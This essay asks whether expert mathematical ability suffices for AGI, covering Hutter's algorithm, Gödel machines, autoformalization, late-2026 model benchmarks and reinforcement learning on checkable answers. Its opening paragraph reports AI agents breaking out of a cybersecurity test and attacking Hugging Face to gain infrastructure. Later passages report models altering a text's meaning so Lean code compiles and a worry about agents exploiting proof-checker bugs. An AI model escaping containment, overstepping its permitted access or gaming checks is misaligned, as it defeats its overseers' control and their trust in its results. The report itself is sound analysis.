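AI agents have already shown a limited form of this behaviour. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, partly because it might be useful later. They could do this because they were good at hacking and at working together, neither of which requires proving theorems.

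## Could a perfect theorem prover do everything else?

A perfect theorem prover would be a machine that can only prove theorems. A person would give it some axioms and a statement in a formal language, and if the statement had a proof of reasonable length, the machine would soon print one. It would find proofs better than any mathematician, although it could not prove statements that the axioms leave open. If it could also run a business or diagnose an illness, expert mathematical ability might be sufficient for AGI. That may be possible, because people can restate many practical tasks as theorems.

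### Turning a task into a theorem

Suppose a bakery has two ovens, each of which holds one order at a time, and four orders that need 3, 2, 2 and 1 hours of baking. The owner wants to finish as early as possible, so she asks the prover to prove that the orders can be split between the ovens with neither running for more than four hours. One proof puts the 3-hour and 1-hour orders in one oven and the two 2-hour orders in the other, which gives her the schedule. The prover can also show that no schedule is faster, because the orders need eight hours of baking in total and two ovens provide less than that in under four hours.

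Some proofs show that a thing exists without identifying it. The owner can still find a schedule by asking narrower questions. She first asks whether a four-hour schedule exists with the 3-hour order in the first oven, then adds the other orders to the question one by one until each has an oven.

Checking a computer program works in a similar way. A programmer who has written a program to sort lists of numbers can ask for a proof that, for every list, the program stops and returns the same numbers in ascending order. Tests can't establish this, because they can cover only some of the infinitely many possible lists.

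A perfect prover would also be dangerous, because it could break online encryption. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that online encryption systems rely on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of large numbers. The statement "This number is the product of two smaller whole numbers" has a very short proof, which gives the two factors and multiplies them. A machine that quickly found every short proof could therefore find the factors.

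### Hutter's algorithm

Theorem proving can also speed up other programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that starts with any program, or any exact definition of the desired answers, and looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers.

An earlier method, Levin search, runs every possible program in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and checks their answers. It works well only if answers are quick to check, and each extra bit in the length of the successful program doubles the bound on the search's running time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that Hutter's main idea was to search through proofs instead of programs. A program that has been proved correct needs no further checking.

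Hutter's algorithm runs three processes at the same time:

1. The first gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the right answer within a time limit t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list. The limit is a formula that depends on the input, such as "the square of the input's length".
2. The second also gets 10%. It calculates these time limits for the current input, x, and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
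3. The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit so far. It allows one step, then starts again and allows two, then four, then eight, each time using the best program available. When a program finishes, the algorithm prints its answer and stops.

Hutter proves that the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p(x)) + c_p.

Here t_p(x) is the time limit of p for the input x, and time(t_p(x)) is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The numbers d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. The bound holds for every program with the necessary proof, including the fastest such program, even if nobody has discovered it yet.

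The factor of 5 comes mostly from the repeated doubling. The last run may be up to twice as long as necessary, and all the earlier runs together take about as long as the last one, so the total is up to 4 × t_p(x). The third process gets only 80% of the computing time, so the factor rises to 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

For example, the standard way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps. A cleverer method takes a fixed multiple of n^2.81 steps. Given only the standard method, Hutter's algorithm would be at most about five times slower than the cleverer one on very large tables. If an even better method exists and has the necessary proof, the algorithm would come within a factor of five of that too.

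The constants make this useless in practice. If the proof about p is L bits long, c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a multiple of L². Even if that multiple is 1, a proof of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, gives a c_p of about 10^36 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would take 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10^309. The other constant, d_p, is 40 × 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)), where l(p) and l(t_p) are the lengths in bits of the program and its time limit. If these are 200 and 50 bits, d_p is about 7 × 10^76.

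The constant c_p does not depend on the input, so it matters less for harder inputs, but only once the calculation itself takes longer than c_p. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and suggests that better theorem provers could reduce them. A perfect prover could find a good program and its proof without trying every string of symbols. It would then be close to an ideal solver for any exactly defined problem. But Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

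### A machine that rewrites itself

Hutter's algorithm calculates answers, but an AGI would also have to act, observe the results and improve. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a machine that does these things with the help of theorem proving. It starts with an ordinary program for choosing actions and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its software, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its goal, such as getting as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

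The machine searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would serve the goal better than not switching. When it finds both, it switches. The new program can replace any of the old software, including the part that searches for proofs. It can also replace the goal, but only if the machine has proved that this would serve the old goal better.

The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, because a machine that doesn't switch might still find a better program later. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine-controlled agent that needs food at 8 p.m. Its fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the perfect route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and improve the route on the way. In another case, a machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend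 ten years building faster hardware.

The machine can also use observations in its proofs. A special instruction reads part of its memory, which may contain sensor data, and records the contents as a theorem without deriving it from anything else. One such theorem might be that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555.

A Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove, however good they are. It may also take a very long time to find its first provable improvement. It tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If the shortest useful program consists of 20 instructions chosen from 50 possible ones, its share is about one step in 10^34. At 10^18 steps a second, that program would run one step about every 300 million years. Schmidhuber points out that the machine could prove that a faster search would be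 better and switch to it, but it would have to find that proof with the slow search.

A perfect prover would remove this delay, and the resulting machine would be a much better candidate for AGI than a prover alone. But a lot of its generality would come from its goal, its sensors and its assumptions about the world, all of which its designers would supply.

### Szegedy's path to general AI

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed a more practical route in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He regards mathematical reasoning as reasoning about anything that people can describe unambiguously, such as a computer chip or a physical theory. He argues that a system that could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics could probably also learn any science that people had stated precisely. In his view, this would be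 "a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence". Excellence in one area would not be enough, because each area has its own kinds of argument and human mathematicians need years to master a few areas.

To learn this much mathematics, the system would have to read it. Only a tiny part of mathematics existed in formal language in 2019, and people were translating the rest very slowly. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Szegedy therefore wanted AI to do the translation, a task he called autoformalization. He expected translation and reasoning to improve each other, since a better reasoner can fill larger gaps in a written proof, and a better translator gives the reasoner more to learn from. A system that explored formal mathematics without reading human mathematics would have no reliable way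 to tell which theorems were interesting, and people might not understand what it found.

Szegedy also described how the plan could fail. A system that accepted bad translations would learn from them and produce worse ones. A system might also translate one area well but never learn to translate another.

He predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within ten years, and that the best way to get there was to create a superhuman mathematician first. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* questions his related forecast of a "human level" mathematical reasoner, asking which humans he meant.

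Translation has improved about as fast as Szegedy hoped. In 2022 Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, found in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Armstrong (2026) reported that AI agents had turned a 145-page paper of his into about 270,000 lines of Lean in 36 hours. In April he had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year.

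This success only weakly supports the claim that mathematics leads to general intelligence. Armstrong used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, whose predecessors learned from general text and could converse and write about almost anything before they were good at formal proof. Szegedy had hoped for the opposite order, with mathematics leading to general ability. He later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, in which mathematics counts for only 10% of the score.

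Several companies are nevertheless pursuing ideas like Szegedy's. A Topos Institute (2026) talk on autoformalization names Math Inc, Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom. Szegedy discussed his own goal of "verifiable superintelligence" while at another company, Morph Labs. According to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he sees autoformalization as a way to make AI safer and create reliable data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields.

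Harmonic is developing what it calls "mathematical superintelligence", which it hopes will make fewer factual errors than other AI. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that in October 2026 the company extended its Aristotle system from mathematical proofs to C software and chip designs. The American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle rebuilt some of its reactor's control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. This is good evidence that theorem proving is useful outside mathematics. But the new service checks software and chips against specified requirements, as EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) notes, so someone has to decide what those requirements are.

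### What a prover still needs

A prover can produce a correct proof and still solve the wrong problem. Suppose the programmer with the sorting program asks only for a proof that the output is always in ascending order, and forgets to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor similarly warn mathematicians in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author thinks. The bakery's owner could make a similar mistake by forgetting to mention that a wedding cake has to be ready by noon.

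AI can introduce such mistakes too. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a system rewarded for producing Lean code that compiles may change the meaning of a text to get the code to compile. The paper also finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. A Lean proof can still be valid in such a case, but it doesn't confirm the written argument. Armstrong guards against changes to the theorems themselves by having the most important statements written in Lean first and then "frozen", so the agents working on the proofs cannot alter them.

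A prover also needs facts. From the axioms about the bakery, it can prove that the orders will take four hours if both ovens work. It cannot prove that both ovens work, so somebody has to check them. If one broke down this morning, the schedule is useless even though the theorem is still true.

Schmidhuber's special instruction adds observations to the machine's proofs only as bits. To infer from "bits 6 to 9 were 1001" that the second oven is cold, the machine needs axioms about how its sensors relate to the world. It also needs assumptions about how the future relates to the past, because no observation of yesterday's oven logically implies anything about tomorrow's. Schmidhuber replies that designers can add the axioms of probability theory and a range of possible environments. The machine can then prove which action has the better expected result, often without calculating the exact benefit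 of each. But its conclusions would still depend on which environments the designers included and how likely they assumed each to be.

Finally, the system has to know where it is in the world it reasons about. Two identical delivery robots in the bakery, one at the front door and one at the back, might have the same axioms and the same perfect prover. Both can prove that the robot at the front door should turn left and the robot at the back door should turn right. Neither can act on this until it knows which robot it is, and it can't learn that from theorems that both can prove. Each has to find out by observation, for example by reading a sign on the door, and has to know that the camera showing the sign is its own.

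The designers of a Gödel machine deal with part of this problem in advance by describing the machine's hardware and initial software in its axioms. If a technician later installed a slower processor without updating the axioms, the machine's proofs would still follow the rules, but some of its conclusions about itself would be false. It is also hard for the machine to read its own memory, because the program that reads the memory changes some of it. Schmidhuber's machine therefore first checks whether the part to be read would stay the same during the reading.

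### Is formalizing a problem a general skill?

A defender of Szegedy could answer that all three gaps are translation problems. Turning the owner's wishes into a formal goal is a kind of formalization, and so is turning a camera image into the statement "the second oven is cold" or "I am at the back door." Szegedy uses "formalization" broadly enough to include programming, since a programmer also turns an informal description into something a machine can execute. A system that could do this well for any problem would have to understand a great deal about the world and about what people want, so it might already have most of what a prover lacks.

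There is some evidence that formalization is a general skill, at least within mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading AI models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. The models received a written proof of each theorem and had to translate it into Lean, writing any definitions and intermediate results missing from Lean's library. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on how well a model could build this missing material. Szegedy had feared that translation might never carry over from one area to another, but this result suggests that the boundaries between areas are no longer the main difficulty.

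Preserving the meaning is still a problem. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) measured how often AI translations of mathematics kept the meaning of the original. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, succeeded 41.9% and 34.1% of the time on their own, and 79.8% and 62.4% with Ganesh's system. Mathematical papers are unusually precise, so instructions for running a bakery would probably be harder to translate faithfully.

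Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, and in this sense they rank the task as harder than the halting problem. As with Turing's result, this does not prevent a program from handling the texts that people actually write. The program could also ask the writers what they mean. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that asks the author whenever a statement in a paper has more than one possible reading, because only the author knows which is right. Asking the owner of a bakery may help less than asking the author of a theorem, since people often discover what they want only when they see a plan they dislike.

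A perfect prover could help with this by working out the consequences of a goal before anyone acts on it. It might prove that an empty list counts as correctly sorted, or that the cheapest schedule requires the baker to work for 20 hours without a break. Someone still has to choose which consequences to check and recognise which are unacceptable. A system that could do this reliably in any area of life, and also had a perfect prover, might well be an AGI. But much of its ability would come from understanding what people want, and a machine can prove theorems perfectly without that understanding.

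## What can AI systems with expert mathematics still not do?

By late 2026, several AI systems could do expert mathematics. If one of them lacks general intelligence, expert mathematics is not sufficient for AGI. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are good candidates. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result about whole numbers proved in the 1990s, in 30 hours. Both models can do more than mathematics, so whether they lack general intelligence depends on what they still do badly.

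### Freelance projects

Paid work provides some of the best evidence. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. They were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. An AI receives the client's instructions and files and has to hand in finished work. It succeeds if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

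*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest scores from Anthropic's own comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. GPT-6 Astra can answer nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest questions but falls short of the professional on about four out of five freelance projects.

Poor equipment probably isn't the main reason. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in the July 2026 round had a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which cost more to run. Conditions may have differed slightly for the November scores.

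One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the original emerald cut, and realistic pictures of the result. Fable 5, the best AI model in July, did much better than earlier ones, but it gave the prongs that hold the stone a crude rounded shape, which made the ring look unprofessional.

The Index compares one AI with many specialists, because its projects came from 358 freelancers who each worked in their own field. An architect who also had to transcribe music and animate an advertisement would probably fail at most of the projects, and an average adult would fail at nearly all of them. The Index therefore tests whether AI can replace professionals in general, and these scores don't show that the models are less capable than an ordinary person.

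### Research and office work

Epoch AI also compares models with specialists by testing them on its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Neither met the standard for an employee on any task.

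A model can meet 82% of the criteria and still fail every task, because one serious fault can make a piece of work unusable. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the October round, Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The model's chart contained so much information that readers would have struggled to follow it, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but had more difficulty turning them into feasible experiments.

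OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI did the work of the company's researchers in October, a month after OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. GPT-6 Astra was then the company's leading public model. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

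Researchers presumably delegate tasks they think an agent can manage, so the success rate across all their work would probably be lower than 46%. They may also have begun to delegate harder work as the agents improved, in which case the doubling from 23% in March understates the improvement.

### New games and robot arms

The models do much better at unfamiliar puzzles. The best example is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the games of ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter that preserved its reasoning. Without the adapter it did much worse, as a person would if they kept forgetting why they had made their earlier moves.

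MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, considers the adapter reasonable if products such as ChatGPT normally preserve reasoning in the same way. But it objects that OpenAI's launch chart exaggerates GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessors, because the chart compares this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. ARC Prize still regards the result as a real advance in interactive reasoning.

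GPT-6 Astra is also fairly good at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Physical work is harder to assess. In RoboDojo Sim, a model handles objects with two simulated robot arms. Hinchcliffe reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. Anthropic ran both models in its own set-up, which may have suited Claude better. Claude's score is impressive for a language model, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult, such as worn parts and slippery surfaces. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether either model could run a robot in someone's kitchen.

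Physical tasks matter only for some definitions of AGI. Mollick's definition and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leave them out, and a person who cannot move their arms is no less intelligent. But a definition based on most paid work would include them, because many jobs in building, nursing and transport involve physical tasks.

### Learning, planning and consistency

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis said that AI systems still could not learn continually from experience, plan over long periods, or perform consistently across tasks. Many people who could never prove a new theorem can do all three.

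Continual learning means that experience changes what a system can do later. Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it. The released model can use what it reads during a task and keep notes for the next one, but the model itself does not change. A new designer whose first two charts are corrected will usually remember next month what the editor wants. Notes can provide some of this memory, just as an adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning helped it learn new games. They may not be enough when the lesson is hard to put into words. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from and still did not learn it.

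This is probably the most important of the three gaps, because ordinary adults learn this way in every job they take. The benchmarks also measure it least. Most give a model separate tasks and start afresh each time, so they cannot show whether it would improve over six months in the same job.

The evidence about long-term planning is mixed. In the July results of the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 was the best model, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that would take a person longer. This suggests that length is not the main obstacle. Models could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, although a skilled person can do either quickly. They took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours.

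Even the long projects in the Index took professionals only days or weeks. People also make plans that last for years, such as training as a doctor or building a company, and have to revise them when circumstances change. No benchmark of this kind tests planning over years, and it would be difficult to create one for models that are only a few months old.

The ORGWorld benchmark tested the consistency of 18 models over simulated nine-hour workdays, in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Another 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

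Most offices would not keep an employee who failed on three days out of ten, but a worker can fail that often even if mistakes are rare. If a day's work consists of 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99.6% of the time will complete only about 67% of the days. People make mistakes at least this often in many kinds of work, but they usually notice and correct them before the end of the day. The models may therefore need to get better at catching their mistakes more than they need to make fewer. Catching them is harder because the models tend to overrate their own work.

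### Do olympiad medallists still fail at easy problems?

Hassabis gave mathematics as an example of inconsistency in AI systems. He said they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made mistakes on some elementary problems, and he thought a true general intelligence should not be so uneven. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". A month earlier, his colleagues Morris, Altman et al. (2026) had made the more general observation, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, that models reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

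The remark is probably less true of the newest models. Mollick, who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe. This is one user's opinion, but it fits Epoch's results, where the main complaints concern originality and judgment.

A near-perfect score on FrontierMath does not show that a model has stopped making elementary mistakes, because the benchmark contains no elementary problems. The best check would be to ask the model the same easy question in hundreds of different wordings and count the wrong answers.

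GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment is a better example of what Hassabis was worried about. A competent research assistant would have suspected that something had gone wrong and checked the length limit before drawing conclusions from the missing answers. This check takes no advanced knowledge, but a model that helps to solve problems no human could solve can still fail to make it.

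### Which gaps will last?

Many of these weaknesses are shrinking quickly. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best AI succeeded at 2.5% of its freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. The highest score has doubled about every three months. It can double only once more, and the remaining projects may be the hardest, so the trend may not continue. But a claim made in the summer that AI was hopeless at freelance work would have needed revising by the autumn.

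Epoch has seen the same kind of change. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his job, AI failed at every task. By October 2026, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If the October and November scores are comparable, the leading score then rose by 17 points in a month. Mantell and Stewart report that, in six months, the best models also went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The game rewards planning because players choose cards early that may become useful only much later.

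Some gaps also come from how people set up the model. The clearest example is the adapter for ARC-AGI-3, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points without changing the model. The Center for AI Safety also found that the agent that reviewed work for the Remote Labor Index improved results, because agents working alone overrated their own work. Epoch's employees know things about its readers, its past projects and each other's preferences that may never have been written down. A new human colleague would lack this information too, at least for the first few weeks.

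Such aids count against a system's generality only when a person has to design new ones for every kind of task, because then that person supplies part of the generality.

In some areas, models already do better than professionals. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions, designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It says they also helped engineers move programs from one system to another when this would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on as many practical tasks as its writers could think of and concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer.

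The models' strengths also span many fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering. This is surprising, because programming is much closer to mathematics than law is. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at difficult, complex or long tasks, but not noticeably better for most everyday purposes. Tests made up of easy tasks would therefore miss much of the recent progress.

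### Expert mathematicians without general intelligence?

Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 refutes the claim that expert mathematics is sufficient for AGI depends on the definition of AGI.

Expert mathematical ability is not sufficient for AGI under Hassabis's definition, which allows no exceptions, because Fable 5.2 cannot yet design graphics to Epoch's standard and some humans can. This is almost as clear under OpenAI's charter, which concerns most economically valuable work. Fable 5.2 matches professionals on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-6 Astra does so on about a fifth. These freelance projects are not representative of all paid work, but they favour AI in one respect, since all of them can be done on a computer.

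Under Mollick's definition, Fable 5.2 is only "almost" an AGI, and a few more months of progress at the recent rate could produce a system that meets the definition. Fable 5.2 would therefore be a poor counterexample to the claim that expert mathematical ability is sufficient for AGI, because the argument would depend on exactly how many tasks count as "most" and how good an expert has to be.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, poor lasting memory could be enough to keep a model from counting as AGI, because a model that stored new memories as badly as GPT-5 could not score above 90%. The result is less certain under Chollet's definition. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can learn new things about as well as people do, at least within one game, but unlike the model, a person also remembers the game a year later.

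Neither model is a counterexample for Chen and colleagues or for Agüera y Arcas, because they believe earlier, weaker models were already AGIs. The tests of professional work give their view some support, because most adults would fail them too. The strongest evidence against it is that ordinary adults learn on the job, notice when a result makes no sense and can usually get through a working day.

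A defender of sufficiency could also deny that these models are expert mathematicians. If expertise includes asking good questions and developing theories, no current AI has clearly shown it, so none is a clear example of an expert mathematician without general intelligence. This defence works only while AI remains weak at those parts of mathematics. Anyone who uses it must also accept that proving important theorems is not enough for AGI.

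GPT-6 Astra is therefore the clearest counterexample under OpenAI's own definition of AGI, provided that proving theorems and answering research-level questions are enough for mathematical expertise. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would disagree. Latent Space reports that he said at the model's launch that AGI had arrived.

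## Why did AI master mathematics before most other work?

When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best AI still failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This is largely because a computer can check many mathematical answers cheaply and reliably. Developers can therefore let a model practise on millions of problems without paying anyone to grade its answers, which is possible in few other kinds of work.

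### Learning from checked answers

A language model first learns by imitating text that people wrote. This works best where people have written many good solutions, but they have written few for hard problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need written solutions, because a program checks the model's answer and gives it a score, which is the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes this as checking the model's answer instead of showing it the steps.

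*ReSyn* (2026) describes the training as a loop, which might run like this:

1. A program picks a problem with a known answer, such as "What is the smallest whole number with exactly ten divisors?"
2. The model writes several solutions, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
3. A checker gives 1 point to each solution that ends with the right answer, 48, and 0 to the rest.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely.

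After many rounds with different problems, the kinds of reasoning that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

One popular version of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so in the simplest form of the method each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for problems the model solves only sometimes. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, chose problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. Imitation has to come first because a model that had never read any mathematics would almost never succeed, leaving it almost nothing to learn from.

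*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on rewards like these began to recheck its work and switch strategies without being given worked examples of doing so.

Checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simple checker may also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2".

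Formal proofs avoid both problems because Lean checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by attempting proofs in Lean. People had written far too few problems in Lean to train it, so DeepMind used AI to translate ordinary problems into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof practised on 80 million problems. Even a mistranslated problem can be good practice, because Lean can still check a proof of it.

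### Searching for an answer

A reliable checker is also useful after training, when the model attempts a new problem. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof in 500 attempts, and Lean will identify it.

Without a checker, one can ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. A checker that makes occasional mistakes is also much less useful than a reliable one. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. The harder the problem, the more accurate the checker has to be, and few checkers outside mathematics and computing are accurate enough for problems that a model almost always gets wrong.

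AlphaProof can also learn during the search. For a very hard problem, it creates many variants and trains only on these and the original. Mathematicians do something similar when they try a special case first.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical constructions by having a language model write and improve computer programs and then scoring them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have found any one of these improvements in a few months. But AlphaEvolve let one team try problems from several areas of mathematics without being experts in all of them.

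### What Lean and Mathlib add

Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, saves people and AI from proving everything from scratch. It covers algebra, analysis, probability, number theory and much else. Lean's website compares it to the standard libraries that programmers use to avoid rewriting basic tools. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that the Riemann proof doesn't directly depend on any other library. Alpöge and Claude could use anything in Mathlib's roughly two million lines, but they had to supply the remaining 17 million themselves.

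Hundreds if not thousands of people built the Mathlib library over several years. Marcus considers it an important reason why AI's success in mathematics may not spread to other fields. Medicine has nothing like it, and Mathlib is of little use for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics.

Lean may have mattered less for finding proofs than for checking them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that the reasoning OpenAI published for its disproof of Erdős's conjecture about equal distances contained no Lean. Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, adds that Google DeepMind's olympiad system worked in Lean one year and in ordinary language the next. Patel also describes how DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and another to check the first model's grading. He says he doesn't know what happens inside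 the leading companies, but the Navier–Stokes proof fits his view, since OpenAI's agents found it before another model translated it into Lean.

Lean matters more once AI produces proofs faster than people can read them. Sanderson observes that even if 99 out of 100 AI-written papers were correct, a mathematician would not know which one to avoid, and finding the error could take a lot of work. He also imagines a program that extends Mathlib for years without supervision, inventing its own conjectures and definitions. The Tau Ceti project already uses AI to build a library of formal mathematics, but according to Lean's *Use Cases*, people write the roadmaps that specify what the library should contain.

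Lean's checks can be wrong. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being asked, but he responded to the worry by writing one of the formally verified checkers that the community later used on the Riemann proof. Mathematics is unusual in that people can also prove theorems about the checker, whereas nobody can prove that a clinical trial has considered every side effect.

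### Mathematics compared with other work

Patel argues that a task must be easy to check and also "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. For example, it is easy to check whether an online order went through, but a shop's website will soon block a program that tries to order a thousand times. The table compares mathematics with three other fields on four features, including grindability.

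| | Mathematics | Software | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking** | Cheap and nearly certain for formal proofs | Cheap, but tests miss some faults | Often slow, costly and uncertain | Slow, and luck affects the result |
| **Repeated attempts** | Unlimited, with no physical experiments | Nearly unlimited, on copies of the program | Few, because patients and time are limited | Few, because customers and markets change |
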